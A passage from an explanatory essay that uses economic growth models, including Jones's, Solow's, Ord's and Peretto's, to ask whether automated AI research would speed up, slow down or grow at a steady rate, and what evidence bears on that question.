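All these forecasts assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present loop, in which people still do much of the work, is strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. On their calibration, it is strong enough if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score compiled from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their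 engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents became available.

The feedback is therefore about 60 per cent of the strength required. This percentage plays the same role as r, so today's p is about 0.8 if β is 0.5, and about 0.6 if β is one. A p below one today is compatible with Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.39, because their figure is for full automation and so includes work that people still do. Cunningham and his co-authors see ample evidence that AI's effect on research productivity has been increasing.

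The margin of error is large here too. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote the paper. In their note on it, they describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. If the true effect were 15 per cent instead of 9, the present loop would already be at the threshold.

### Why a steady trend does not reveal p

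Chan and his co-authors describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly constant amount each year since 2024. This looks like exponential growth with p close to one if each point represents the same percentage improvement, which depends on the choice of scale.

But AI companies have also been adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025 and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Growing inputs can keep software progress steady at many values of p.

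Suppose that a laboratory doubles its research staff every year and its software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year. By Jones's formula for long-run growth, r is 1.2. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, full automation would give a p of 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, it would give 1.05. Both pairs of values produce the same trend, and they could be told apart only if the inputs changed. If the laboratory stopped hiring, progress would slow to half its old rate after two doublings of efficiency in the first case and after four in the second.

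A laboratory below the threshold could show the same trend. If r is 0.8 but the staff doubles 1.5 times a year, software efficiency again doubles 1.2 times a year. If β is 0.5, p would be 0.9 after automation, and progress would slow once software improvements were the only source of additional researchers.

The trend therefore has to be compared with the growth of the inputs, but the available figures are too rough to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. If a third of the spending goes to staff, as one estimate of the cost of training AI models suggests, and the rest goes to compute, then with the growth rates above, research effort doubles about 1.5 to 1.7 times a year.

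The answer then depends on how fast software has improved. One estimate is a threefold gain per year for the main training run (1.6 doublings), which gives an r between 0.9 and 1.1. Another is a tenfold gain per year for the whole process of building an AI system (3.3 doublings), which gives 2.0 to 2.2. Both results reflect growth in compute as well as staff, so they overstate what additional researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. The Stockfish data show that an r calculated by dividing growth rates can be far off even when the rates are known.

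A visible acceleration would not establish that p is above one either. METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Chan and his co-authors, this length first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Stronger feedback could explain the change, but so could faster growth in companies' spending.

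Conversely, the feedback could already be strong enough without anyone noticing. At a p of 1.05 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, with no growth in inputs, the growth rate would rise by only about 23 per cent over two years. Cunningham and his co-authors say that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, so a change of this size would be hard to detect.

Better data from inside the companies would help. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the compute used to train recent models, staff numbers split between researchers and engineers, and spending on each kind of compute. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds two items to this list: the length of each development cycle and the share of an improvement that carries over to the next system.

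A slowdown in hiring or in the supply of chips would be more informative than several more years of the same trend. If both stopped growing and software progress slowed, the present loop would be too weak to sustain the earlier pace. If progress held steady or sped up for several doublings without that growth, p would have to be close to one or above it.

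## Whether an exponent of exactly one is improbable

Nobody can measure p precisely enough to show that it is exactly one, so the case against steady growth rests on a judgement of probability. The fact that one is a single point on the line of possible exponents does not determine how probable it is, though it makes one seem very unlikely to be the true value. Growiec wrote only that economists have no prior reason to believe that the exponent is exactly one, which is a weaker claim than that they have a reason to believe it is something else.

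### From a point to a probability

Concluding that p is "very unlikely" to be exactly one requires a smooth probability distribution over p, in which the chance of any interval shrinks to zero as the interval does. Every exact value of p, including one and 0.83, then has zero probability.

A smooth distribution is a poor choice if there could be a structural reason for an exact value. In empty space, a lamp's brightness is inversely proportional to the distance raised to a power of exactly two, because the light spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. Someone who didn't know this and considered every power between one and three equally likely would have given the right answer a probability of zero.

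Someone who takes this possibility seriously can assign a positive probability to p being exactly one. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some structural reason makes p exactly one, and otherwise consider all values from zero to two equally likely. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish was 0.92, with a standard error of about 0.07. By Bayes' rule, this raises your 10 per cent to about 40 per cent, because such an estimate is more likely if p is exactly one than if p could equally be anything from zero to two. If you had started with a smooth distribution, you would have given exactly one a probability of zero, and no data could have changed that. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such a structural reason could exist.

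### Replication

The best-known reason an exponent might be exactly one is replication. If a factory makes a thousand cars a year, a second factory with the same machines and equally skilled workers makes another thousand. Jones argued that a population also grows by copying. In both cases the exponent is one because the total is a sum of equal contributions.

Copying gives an exponent of exactly one only if the copies are complete and do not interfere with each other. Solow doubted that population growth meets the second condition, since birth rates may depend on how many people there already are. The AK model fails the first, because a company that doubles its machines but not its workers has not copied its factory. Spillovers between firms would have to make up exactly the difference, and Horii knows of no concrete evidence that they do. He also notes that Lucas justified an exponent of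 one for skills on the grounds that it produced sustained income growth, which was what Lucas needed to explain.

Structure can also produce exponents other than one. If new ideas came from combining pairs of old ones, the number of possible pairs would grow with the square of the number of ideas, and p would be two. Anyone who allows for structural reasons for an exponent of exactly one should therefore put some probability on two as well.

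Unlike a second factory, a second laboratory that runs the same experiments as the first adds nothing, because it makes the same discoveries and any number of people can already use those. To contribute as much as the first, it needs different questions that are equally promising. If it can always find them, research returns, λ, equal one.

The replication argument does not imply any particular exponent for the effect of existing knowledge on new research. Copying known ideas adds nothing to the stock of ideas. Doubling the stock requires finding as many new ideas as people have found so far, and these might not help later researchers as much as the existing ones did. Jones, whom Horii quotes, called an exponent of one on knowledge "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns".

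When AI does all the research, p = 1 + λ − β, so steady growth (p = 1) requires λ to equal the fishing-out parameter, β. Running more AI researchers on the same chips is a kind of replication, but that gives no reason to expect the two to be equal, because λ depends on how well researchers divide up their work and β depends on what remains to be discovered. Equality would therefore be a coincidence, and Solow objected to the same kind of coincidence in the models of Harrod and Domar.

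Two simple assumptions would nevertheless make p exactly one. The first is that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is one. The second is that past discoveries don't affect the search for new ones, so φ is zero and β is one. According to Horii, Jones made a convincing case that zero is the most natural value of φ.

Computer chips do not fit the second assumption. Horii cites a finding that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of research effort. If density doubled about every two years over four decades, it doubled about twenty times. The returns ratio r is then nearly 5, Forethought's starting figure for hardware, and if λ is one, β is about 0.2. So earlier progress in chips seems to have helped later research considerably, at least when progress is measured by density.

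### Equations that are not powers

The argument so far assumes that the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of A. Ord objects that this assumption does most of the work in making everything between slowdown and singularity look negligible. Powers are convenient, but the speed could depend on A in some other way:

dA/dt = f(A)

The time A takes to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 gives the time A takes to reach infinity:

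t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If f is always positive, a singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. If f is k·A^p with p above one, the integral equals 1/[(p−1)·g0], the date found earlier.

For A·ln A, the earlier example of acceleration without a singularity, the integral is infinite. Suppose that dA/dt = A·ln A, with time in years, and that A starts at 2. The first doubling takes ln 2 years (0.69), the second takes ln(3/2) years (0.41), and the third takes ln(4/3) years (0.29). The first n doublings take ln(n+1) years in total, which has no upper limit. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8.

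The next table compares three equations that all start with a growth rate of 1 per year. The entries are multiples of the starting level. In the first two columns, A starts at about 2.7, where ln A is 1.

| Years elapsed | A·√(ln A) | A·ln A | A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 595 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 191 | 194 million | 97.7 |
| 4 | 2,981 | about 10^23 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 76,880 | about 10^64 | infinite |

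After four years the first and last columns differ by only 5 per cent, but one reaches infinity a year later and the other never does. Ord gives an example of the slower kind, in which a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, although a reader of the economic models might expect a singularity from the first three months.

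Ord treats a measured exponent above one as only limited evidence of a coming singularity, because whether the integral is finite depends on f at arbitrarily high levels of A. Measurements over a limited range cannot determine that.

The equations in the first two columns belong to a family in which the growth rate is (ln A)^q. If q is above one, there is a singularity. If q is above zero but no higher than one, growth accelerates forever without a singularity, an outcome that never occurs when the growth rate is a power of A. Steady growth still requires a single value, q = 0.

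### How growth could land between the two

Ord thinks A·ln A is plausible when A and ln A have different sources. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because there are more colleagues to learn from, then total progress is proportional to A·ln A. Ord later found that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason in 2003. Kurzweil preferred it to powers above one because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

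In the usual continuous models, Ord considers this middle zone narrow, because duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could push growth out of it. For example, if fishing out changes A·ln A to A^0.9·ln A, the growth rate rises until A reaches about 22,000 and then falls towards zero. If something instead raises the power on A to 1.01, a singularity returns. (The zone becomes much wider in his models where each round of improvement takes time.)

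He replies that whether the middle zone is improbable depends on what one is unsure about. Someone who is sure that f is a power of A, and unsure only of the exponent, will give the middle zone no chance, while someone who is also unsure of the form and thinks A·ln A might be right will give it some. A defender of steady growth can make the same reply, because k·A is at least as simple as A·ln A. But an equation's simplicity is weak evidence that AI research follows it, and neither side has shown that AI research follows its equation.

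### The choice of scale

Whether growth is exponential also depends on how one measures A. In chess, for example, Elo ratings are used to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Ord points out that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

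Suppose a chess program gains 40 Elo points a year. Its rating rises linearly, so p is zero on the Elo scale. Its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 26 per cent a year, so p is one on the strength scale, even though the games are the same. Ord says that papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally well call the chess progress exponential.

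If dA/dt = k·A and B = ln A, then dB/dt = k. Progress can also speed up on one scale while slowing down on another. If A grows with the square of time, A gains more each year than the year before, while ln A gains less.

A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does ln A, and the date is the same. At p = 1.2, the equation for B = ln A is dB/dt = k·e^(0.2B). With k at 1 per year and A starting at one, both A and B reach infinity after five years. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that grow without bound together. He also notes that changing the scale can remove acceleration in the growth rate. If A follows a double exponential, its growth rate rises forever, but ln A has a constant growth rate.

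One measure can become infinite while another stays finite. METR's time horizon for AI tasks could in principle become infinite, as a mean time between failures can. Ord explains that this would only mean the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and other systems could do harder tasks with less compute.

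The probability argument also depends on the choice of scale. Whether "AI progress" will have an exponent of exactly one is not a definite question until a measure is chosen, because the answer could be yes for one measure and no for its logarithm. Looking for a scale on which progress is steady would not help, since Growiec's conversions can turn many other patterns into exponential growth.

Measuring computing efficiency avoids much of the problem, because the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to efficiency, not to its logarithm. The Stockfish study did this by converting chess ratings into equivalent gains in computer speed.

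However, this measure leaves out the growth of intelligence. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI systems on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited compute. Efficiency could then go to infinity while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

### Steady growth in a changing economy

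The same issue arises for American income per person, the best-known example of steady growth. Horii fits a trend of 1.58 per cent a year to it from 1830 to 2018. He argues that economists have been looking for something underlying this trend that grows exponentially, and that it may not exist.

Statisticians measure real gross domestic product (GDP) by valuing the goods of two adjacent years at the same prices, calculating the growth rate between them and chaining the yearly rates together. A constant growth rate means that each year's additions are a constant fraction of existing output at current prices, even if the goods keep changing.

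In Horii's basic model, a constant population invents a fixed number of new goods each year. Productivity in making each good, q, rises according to dq/dt = b·q^p, where b is the initial growth rate. Because p is below one, the growth rate of productivity falls as the good ages. As the good gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total, because goods are poor substitutes for one another. Spending moves towards newer goods, for which productivity is still growing quickly.

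Measured growth is the average rate of improvement across all goods, weighted by spending. In the long run, goods of each age always receive the same share of spending, so this average is constant:

g = b·(p − ε)/(1 − ε), for p above ε and up to one

Here ε, the elasticity of substitution between goods, is below one. If new goods improve by 4 per cent a year at first and ε is 0.5, measured growth is 2 per cent a year at p = 0.75 and 2.4 per cent at p = 0.8. A small change in p changes the growth rate slightly, but the rate stays constant over time. At p = 0.5 or below, spending on old goods falls too slowly and growth gradually falls to zero.

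The model removes the need for spillovers of an exact strength, but it still assumes that every new good starts with the same productivity and the same b. If later goods improved a little more slowly than earlier ones, measured growth would gradually fall along with b. This assumption is closer to replication than to an arbitrary exponent, since each generation of goods repeats the history of the last, but the economy might not repeat itself exactly.

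Horii also separates measured growth from welfare. In the long run of his basic model, measured GDP grows exponentially, while consumers' utility rises by a fixed amount each year, in proportion to the number of new goods. Doubling the flow of inventions would double this yearly gain but leave the GDP growth rate unchanged. Advertising that draws people to newer goods would raise measured growth even if the appeal of those goods were an illusion.

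His mechanism depends on an index that covers many goods and follows shifts in spending between them. The efficiency of AI software at a given task is a single quantity with no such shifts, so its growth rate would fall if p were below one.

### Which claims of improbability hold up

The claim that an exponent of exactly one is improbable is most defensible for software efficiency with fixed compute and fully automated research. In that case, steady growth requires λ to equal β. Replication gives a reason to expect λ to be near one, but nobody has given a reason for β to match λ. Unless some other process links the two, it is reasonable to treat exact equality as very unlikely.

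The exponent p is much more likely to be close to one than exactly one. Eth and Davidson's range for r, from 0.5 to 2, puts p between 0.75 and 1.5 if β is 0.5. If all values of p in that range are equally likely, there is a 27 per cent chance that p lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which would keep the growth rate within a factor of two over ten doublings. The chance that the growth rate stays within a factor of two over a hundred doublings is about 3 per cent. If β is one, the range for p is twice as wide and both chances are halved. At the recent pace of software progress, ten doublings take about four years, so several years of roughly steady growth would not be surprising even if p is not exactly one.

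Even if an exponent of exactly one is improbable, it doesn't follow that self-improvement must either fizzle or head for a singularity, because that prediction also assumes that f is a power of A. Under other equations, even if they cover a narrow range, the growth rate can rise forever without a singularity. Nor can anyone defend the claim that AI progress in general cannot be steady without choosing a measure of progress and explaining why that measure, rather than its logarithm, matters for the next round of research.

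## Mechanisms that hold growth steady

With fully automated research and fixed compute, steady growth requires research returns, λ, to equal the fishing-out parameter, β. With a balancing mechanism, λ and β can lie anywhere within a range, because some other quantity adjusts until the growth rate returns to a constant value. By Growiec's theorem, any such mechanism must still contain an exact condition, but there may be a better reason to expect that condition to hold than to expect λ to equal β.

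### Solow's adjusting ratio

The oldest example is Solow's 1956 answer to Harrod and Domar, whose models needed capital to grow exactly as fast as the workforce and its productivity combined. Solow let output per unit of capital, z, change. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s·z. Let the workforce and its productivity together grow at the rate m, and let capital's share of income be α. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one,

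d(ln z)/dt = (1−α)·(m − s·z)

If capital grows faster than m, the bracket is negative and z falls, which slows the growth of capital. If capital grows more slowly than m, z rises. Either way, z settles where s·z equals m.

Suppose again that people save 12 per cent of output and that capital is worth four years' output, so that capital grows by 3 per cent a year. If m is 2 per cent, capital grows faster than output until it is worth six years' output. If m is 4 per cent, capital grows more slowly than output until it is worth three years' output.

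The mechanism in Solow's model works for any positive saving rate and any α between zero and one, although it can be slow. If α is a third, there is no depreciation, and m, the combined growth rate of the workforce and technology, is 2 per cent, a small gap from the steady growth path takes about 52 years to halve. Exactly steady growth still requires m to be constant, and the model meets this condition by assuming that the workforce and technology both grow exponentially.

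### Growing compute

Compute can do for self-improving AI what the workforce and technology do in Solow's model. Suppose that the stock of chips, C, grows at a constant rate g_C for reasons unrelated to software. With AI doing all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency is g = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g)/dt = λ·g_C − (β−λ)·g

The first term raises the growth rate, because more chips run more AI researchers. If β is greater than λ, the second term lowers it, and does so more strongly the faster A is growing. The two cancel when

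g = λ·g_C/(β−λ)

g rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above it, so growth settles at the same rate from any starting point. With λ at 0.6, β at 1 and g_C at 1 per year, the rate is 1.5 per year, so software efficiency doubles every five and a half months. Jones's population-driven model has the same structure, with people in place of chips.

The condition β > λ is equivalent to p < 1, where p is still the feedback exponent for fixed compute. Steady growth therefore occurs across the whole range in which growth would otherwise fade. At p = 1, the second term vanishes and the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so A follows a double exponential. When p > 1, both terms increase the growth rate.

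The table shows the growth rate per year, assuming that it starts at 1 and that λ is 0.6. In the cases where compute grows, it grows at a rate of 1 per year, which is a little slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total stock of AI chips.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.6, fixed compute | p = 0.6, growing compute | p = 1, growing compute | p = 1.1, growing compute |
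|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 6.0 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 20 | infinite |

With fixed compute, growth is steady only at p = 1. When compute grows, p = 1 is the boundary between steady growth and a singularity. At p = 1.1, growing compute moves the singularity from year ten to a little after year three.

Growth can accelerate greatly before it settles at a constant rate. If β is 0.62, then p is 0.98 and growth eventually settles at 30 per year. A growth rate that starts at 1 per year takes about five and a half years to reach 15. An observer would see growth become fifteen times faster and would have little reason to expect it to level off.

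Automation also raises the growth rate once, even when p is well below one. Suppose people do all the research at first, research effort grows at 1 per year, λ is 0.6, and β is 1. Jones's formula for long-run growth then gives A a growth rate of 0.6 per year. After automation, the research workforce grows with software efficiency as well as with the number of chips. If compute also grows at 1 per year, A's growth rate rises to 1.5 per year, two and a half times the earlier rate, and stays there.

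How quickly growth settles depends on how fast the outside input grows. Dalgaard and Kreiner point out that in Jones's model, the gap between the growth rate and its long-run value closes at a rate of λ times population growth. If λ is one and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, half the gap remains after about 70 years. When the same formula is applied to compute, the rate is λ·g_C, or 0.6 per year in the example, so a small gap halves in about 14 months. The mechanism could therefore steady AI progress within a few years, although it takes generations to steady an economy.

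### When more compute is not enough

The simple model treats all research as automated. If some tasks still need people, growing compute may not be enough to keep progress steady. In Tadepalli's model, more chips supply more AI labour, which can make up for a low efficiency return but not for a low capability return. In the latter case, the tasks only people can do hold research back, and the upper limit on growth does not depend on the amount of AI labour. The growth rate therefore falls towards zero however many chips a company buys, unless its human staff also grows.

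Tadepalli's estimates suggest that AI labour is the likelier bottleneck. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 per year and research staff at about 0.86, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate for the capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

- In 49 per cent, both returns were above one, so growth would accelerate even without more compute.
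- In 37 per cent, only the efficiency return was too low, and steadily growing compute would hold growth steady.
- In 14 per cent, the capability return was too low, so compute alone would not prevent a slowdown.

These percentages describe the spread of the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, and the same applies to the other two. Still, the percentages show that existing data fit self-sustaining acceleration about as well as they fit its absence. Because the estimates divide one growth rate by another, they also assume that the balancing mechanism has already brought growth to a steady rate.

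### What keeps compute growing

Chips grow at a constant rate only if they satisfy dC/dt = g_C·C, a growth equation with an exponent of exactly one. Growiec made a similar objection to Jones, calling exponential population growth "just another knife-edge assumption". He says of more general growth patterns that relaxing one exact condition only pushes it "one level deeper", and the same is true here. If the exponent for chips were 0.9, g_C would fall from 1 to 0.5 per year in ten years, and the growth rate of software would follow, falling from 1.5 towards 0.75.

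Moving the condition from λ and β to the growth of chips is still useful. Nobody has offered a reason for λ to equal β, but there are identifiable reasons why the stock of chips grows, and its growth is easier to observe than either parameter. Software growth also follows chip growth closely enough that roughly exponential growth in chips produces roughly steady progress.

At present, the number of chips grows because companies spend more on them every year. If the stock of computing power has to grow 3.3-fold a year, and each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing power than the year before, spending has to rise about 2.4-fold a year, or 73-fold in five years. An industry that started at half a per cent of the world's output would then need more than a third of it, before allowing for growth in the world economy. On these assumptions, rising budgets could sustain the pace for a few years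 but not for decades.

If the number of chips stopped growing when software was growing at 1.5 per year, and p was 0.6, the software growth rate would halve within 20 months and continue to fall. A gradual slowdown in spending would slow software growth gradually.

Revenue from AI could also pay for the chips, but compute would then no longer be an outside input. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in software efficiency brings x per cent more compute, and that nothing else adds chips. Replacing g_C with x·g in the equation gives

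d(ln g)/dt = [λ·(1+x) − β]·g

The term that sustained growth is now part of the feedback, so steady growth again requires an exact condition, β = λ·(1+x). With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, growth fades if x is below two thirds and accelerates if x is above it.

If outside investors add another 1 per year to the growth of compute, the mechanism works again, but over a narrower range. At x = 0.3, growth settles at 2.7 per year instead of 1.5, and it does not settle unless β is greater than 0.78. The more AI pays for its own chips, the less the outside input can steady growth. Tadepalli holds compute fixed because it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that concern people most. For the same reason, it is reasonable to treat the growth of compute as an outside input over such periods.

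Factories that make more factories would be a longer-lasting source of exponential growth. Forethought's chip production loop works this way. Its exponent is near one but probably not exactly one, so growth would be only approximately exponential.

### Spreading research over more products

The scale effect is the implication that more researchers should mean faster growth. Jones's answer to it was that ideas get harder to find. In 1998 and 1999, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt proposed a different answer that kept the exponent on knowledge at one. In their models, a larger economy has more researchers but also more products to improve, so the number of researchers per product stays the same.

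In the 1930s, Seabury Gilfillan, who studied the history of ships, noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in several ways. For example, James Watt needed a device to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and a 1901 book listed 20 ways to do it. Young (1998) took up this idea in *Growth without Scale Effects*. A bigger market makes it profitable to develop more of these alternatives. Consumers benefit from the choice, but each alternative needs its own research to keep improving.

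In Young's model, a firm pays for research one period before it sells its product. Its cost is proportional to e^(μ·q), where q is the new quality divided by the best quality reached so far and μ is a constant. A 1 per cent rise in quality therefore raises the firm's cost by μ·q per cent. It also raises sales by ε − 1 per cent, where ε measures how readily buyers switch between products. Young shows that firms choose the quality at which these two percentages are equal, which gives

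q = (ε − 1)/μ

Population does not appear in this formula. If ε is 4 and μ is 2.5, quality rises by a factor of 1.2 every period, whether the economy is small or large. Total spending is higher in a larger economy, so more firms enter until each just covers its costs.

Growth is steady for every μ below ε − 1, but only if a 20 per cent improvement takes exactly the same amount of labour however good the product already is. Suppose instead that the labour needed depends on new quality divided by (old quality)^0.95. If quality starts at 1, each period's percentage improvement is smaller than the last, and quality levels off at about 38 times its starting level. With a power of 1.05, the percentage improvements grow every period.

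Young combined research on quality, which can sustain growth by itself, with research on variety, which cannot. Research on variety absorbs the extra researchers. He noted that it could even absorb too many, since more variety can weaken the incentive to improve quality. In that case, a larger economy would grow more slowly.

### The charge of extra exact conditions

Charles Jones in 1999 and Chol-Won Li in 2000 objected that models of this type need more exact conditions than Romer's. The exponent on knowledge must be one, and the number of products must also rise exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products rises with population to the power b, the number of researchers per product rises with population to the power 1−b, so it is constant only when b is one.

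If population grows by 1 per cent a year and b is 0.9, the number of researchers per product doubles in about 700 years. If b is 0.5, it doubles in about 140 years. A growth rate proportional to researchers per product would double over the same time. An approximate match between products and population is therefore good enough for a century or two of economic history, but the mismatch would affect growth much sooner if the research workforce doubled every few months.

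Peretto argues that firms themselves create the conditions for steady growth. When knowledge makes firms more profitable, new firms enter, and each existing firm's market share shrinks by enough to leave it with constant returns to its own research. In *Robust endogenous growth* (2018), he lets total output rise more than proportionally with knowledge and still obtains steady growth for a "thick set of parameter values". He also shows that the economy returns to steady growth from any starting point. Massari and Peretto extend the result to increasing, constant and decreasing returns in *Super-robust endogenous growth* (2026).

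An example much simpler than their models shows how entry can do this. Let Z be the quality of each product and let total sales be proportional to Z^1.2. Each firm spends a fixed share of its sales on research, and each unit of spending adds a fixed amount to Z. If the number of products never changes, dZ/dt is proportional to Z^1.2 and quality becomes infinite in finite time. Now suppose launching a product costs an amount proportional to Z, and firms enter until sales per firm are proportional to this cost. The number of products is then proportional to Z^0.2, sales per firm are proportional to Z, and so dZ/dt is proportional to Z.

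Growth in the example is steady whatever the exponent on total sales. If total sales were proportional to Z^0.9, some products would disappear as Z rose, and sales per firm would again be proportional to Z. But steady growth requires the exponent on the cost of launching a product to be exactly one. If that cost were proportional to Z^1.1, sales per firm would also be proportional to Z^1.1, and growth would accelerate.

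Peretto and Growiec can both be right because Growiec considers a wider range of changes to a model. Peretto varies a model's parameters while keeping the form of its equations fixed, and finds steady growth over a whole region of parameter values. Growiec also allows small changes to the equations themselves, and some of those changes always eliminate steady growth. Peretto's 2016 conference version claimed that such models "do not require knife-edge conditions", which is true of the parameters he varied but not of every assumption in the model.

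### Evidence for and against product variety

In Jones's model, productivity keeps growing at a constant rate only if research effort keeps growing, whereas in the product-variety models research effort only has to keep up with the size of the economy. A long period in which research effort grew more slowly but productivity growth did not slow would therefore count against Jones's model.

Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt argued in 2007 that the trends in productivity and research favour the product-variety models. Ji and Seater (2019) count that paper among several tests, published from 2006 to 2011, that give these models "strong empirical support". However, such tests have limited power because productivity growth in Jones's model can take decades to respond to a change in the growth of research.

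In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors used evidence from individual products to show that researchers in many fields have become less productive over time. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) says this finding directly challenges the assumption that a firm with a constant number of researchers can keep its productivity growing at a constant rate.

Their own model keeps product variety but limits how much each product can be improved. Engineers made film cameras better until little was left to improve, and digital cameras then made new improvements possible in sensors and software. New products replace exhausted ones often enough for average quality to grow at a constant rate. When the model is calibrated to American firms, a fall in population growth from 1 per cent a year to zero lowers growth in income per person only from 2 to 1.78 per cent.

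Growth stays steady in this model only if two assumptions hold exactly: the quality of a new product when it first appears is proportional to the average quality of existing products, and the cost of entering the market rises in proportion to productivity. If new products always started at the same quality, average quality would eventually stop rising. The model can explain why research on any one product gets harder while the economy keeps growing, but only if each generation of inventors starts proportionally further ahead.

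In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell starts from the assumption that a fixed number of researchers per product makes each product improve exponentially. If people gave up some products and moved the researchers to the rest, each remaining product would improve faster. In these models, enough of the old products can make up for missing new ones. So an economy that shrank its range of products quickly enough could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time.

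Taken literally, this requires a continuous range of products and researchers who can switch instantly. Trammell thinks that a milder version does not need those assumptions, and that any country or large firm could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, a 2026 working paper, calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of products available in early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. It concludes that growing variety is probably not the main reason why larger populations have not produced faster growth.

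Young's model escapes this conclusion because additional researchers on a single product achieve so little. With the numbers used above, ten times as much labour per product would raise the improvement per period from a factor of 1.2 to 2.1, and another tenfold increase would raise it only to 3.0. Peretto's models don't need exact parameter values, but Trammell finds that they worsen the problem of excess variety. Massari and Peretto estimate, from a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, that aggregate returns to firms' knowledge are increasing. If so, only the entry of new products keeps growth from accelerating in their model.

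This evidence makes product variety a weaker explanation than it seemed in 2007, though it may still account for part of the record. Trammell guesses that most of the long decline in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find, but he does not want to dismiss the product variety explanation, which many growth theorists accept.

### Growth that becomes linear in the limit

Solow's mechanism depends on output per unit of capital being able to fall as far as necessary. In 1990, Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli showed what happens if it cannot. Suppose that output is a·K + b·K^α, where K is capital and α is below one. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate

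g = s·a + s·b·K^(α−1)

The second part fades as capital accumulates, so growth slows toward the floor s·a. With s at 20 per cent and a at 0.15, the floor is 3 per cent a year. Any positive value of a gives lasting growth, and small changes in a change the growth rate only slightly.

The exact condition is that K has an exponent of one in the term a·K. This term describes what capital can produce without workers, and Dalgaard and Kreiner mention an unwelcome consequence, that capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. Growiec uses the same equation to show how sensitive the outcome is to linear terms. Adding even a very small linear term to an equation with an exponent below one makes growth exponential in the long run. Subtracting a linear term, as depreciation does, brings growth to a halt.

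Dalgaard and Kreiner, replying to Jones, apply the same idea to knowledge. Returns to knowledge may be decreasing, constant or increasing, or may switch between these, as long as the growth rate eventually approaches a positive constant. They argue that it will if new knowledge always leads to some new ideas.

The condition in that last step is too weak. With a feedback exponent of 0.9, each additional piece of knowledge produces some new ideas, but the growth rate still falls to zero because the number produced keeps shrinking. The growth rate has a positive floor only if that number stays above some fixed amount. Dalgaard and Kreiner also assume that growth is not explosive, which rules out the other way the growth rate could fail to settle. They show that an equation need not be linear at present levels of knowledge, but they still need it to become exactly linear later.

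Martin Weitzman offered a reason in 1998 why research might produce steady exponential growth. Inventors often combine existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Eventually there are more promising combinations than people can examine, so their capacity to process ideas limits progress. Growth might then approach a constant rate, but only if this capacity keeps growing in proportion to the stock of ideas. If it stayed fixed, people would add the same number of ideas every year and the growth rate would fall toward zero.

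### Which mechanisms apply to AI research

AI would change Weitzman's mechanism, since AI systems could examine the combinations themselves. Their capacity is C·A, the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency, so with fixed compute it is proportional to A. If examining a combination always took the same amount of work and had the same chance of success, dA/dt would be proportional to A and growth would be steady. This is the case where λ and β both equal one. Nobody has shown that AI research meets these conditions, and the chance of success would fall over time if AI systems examined the most promising combinations first.

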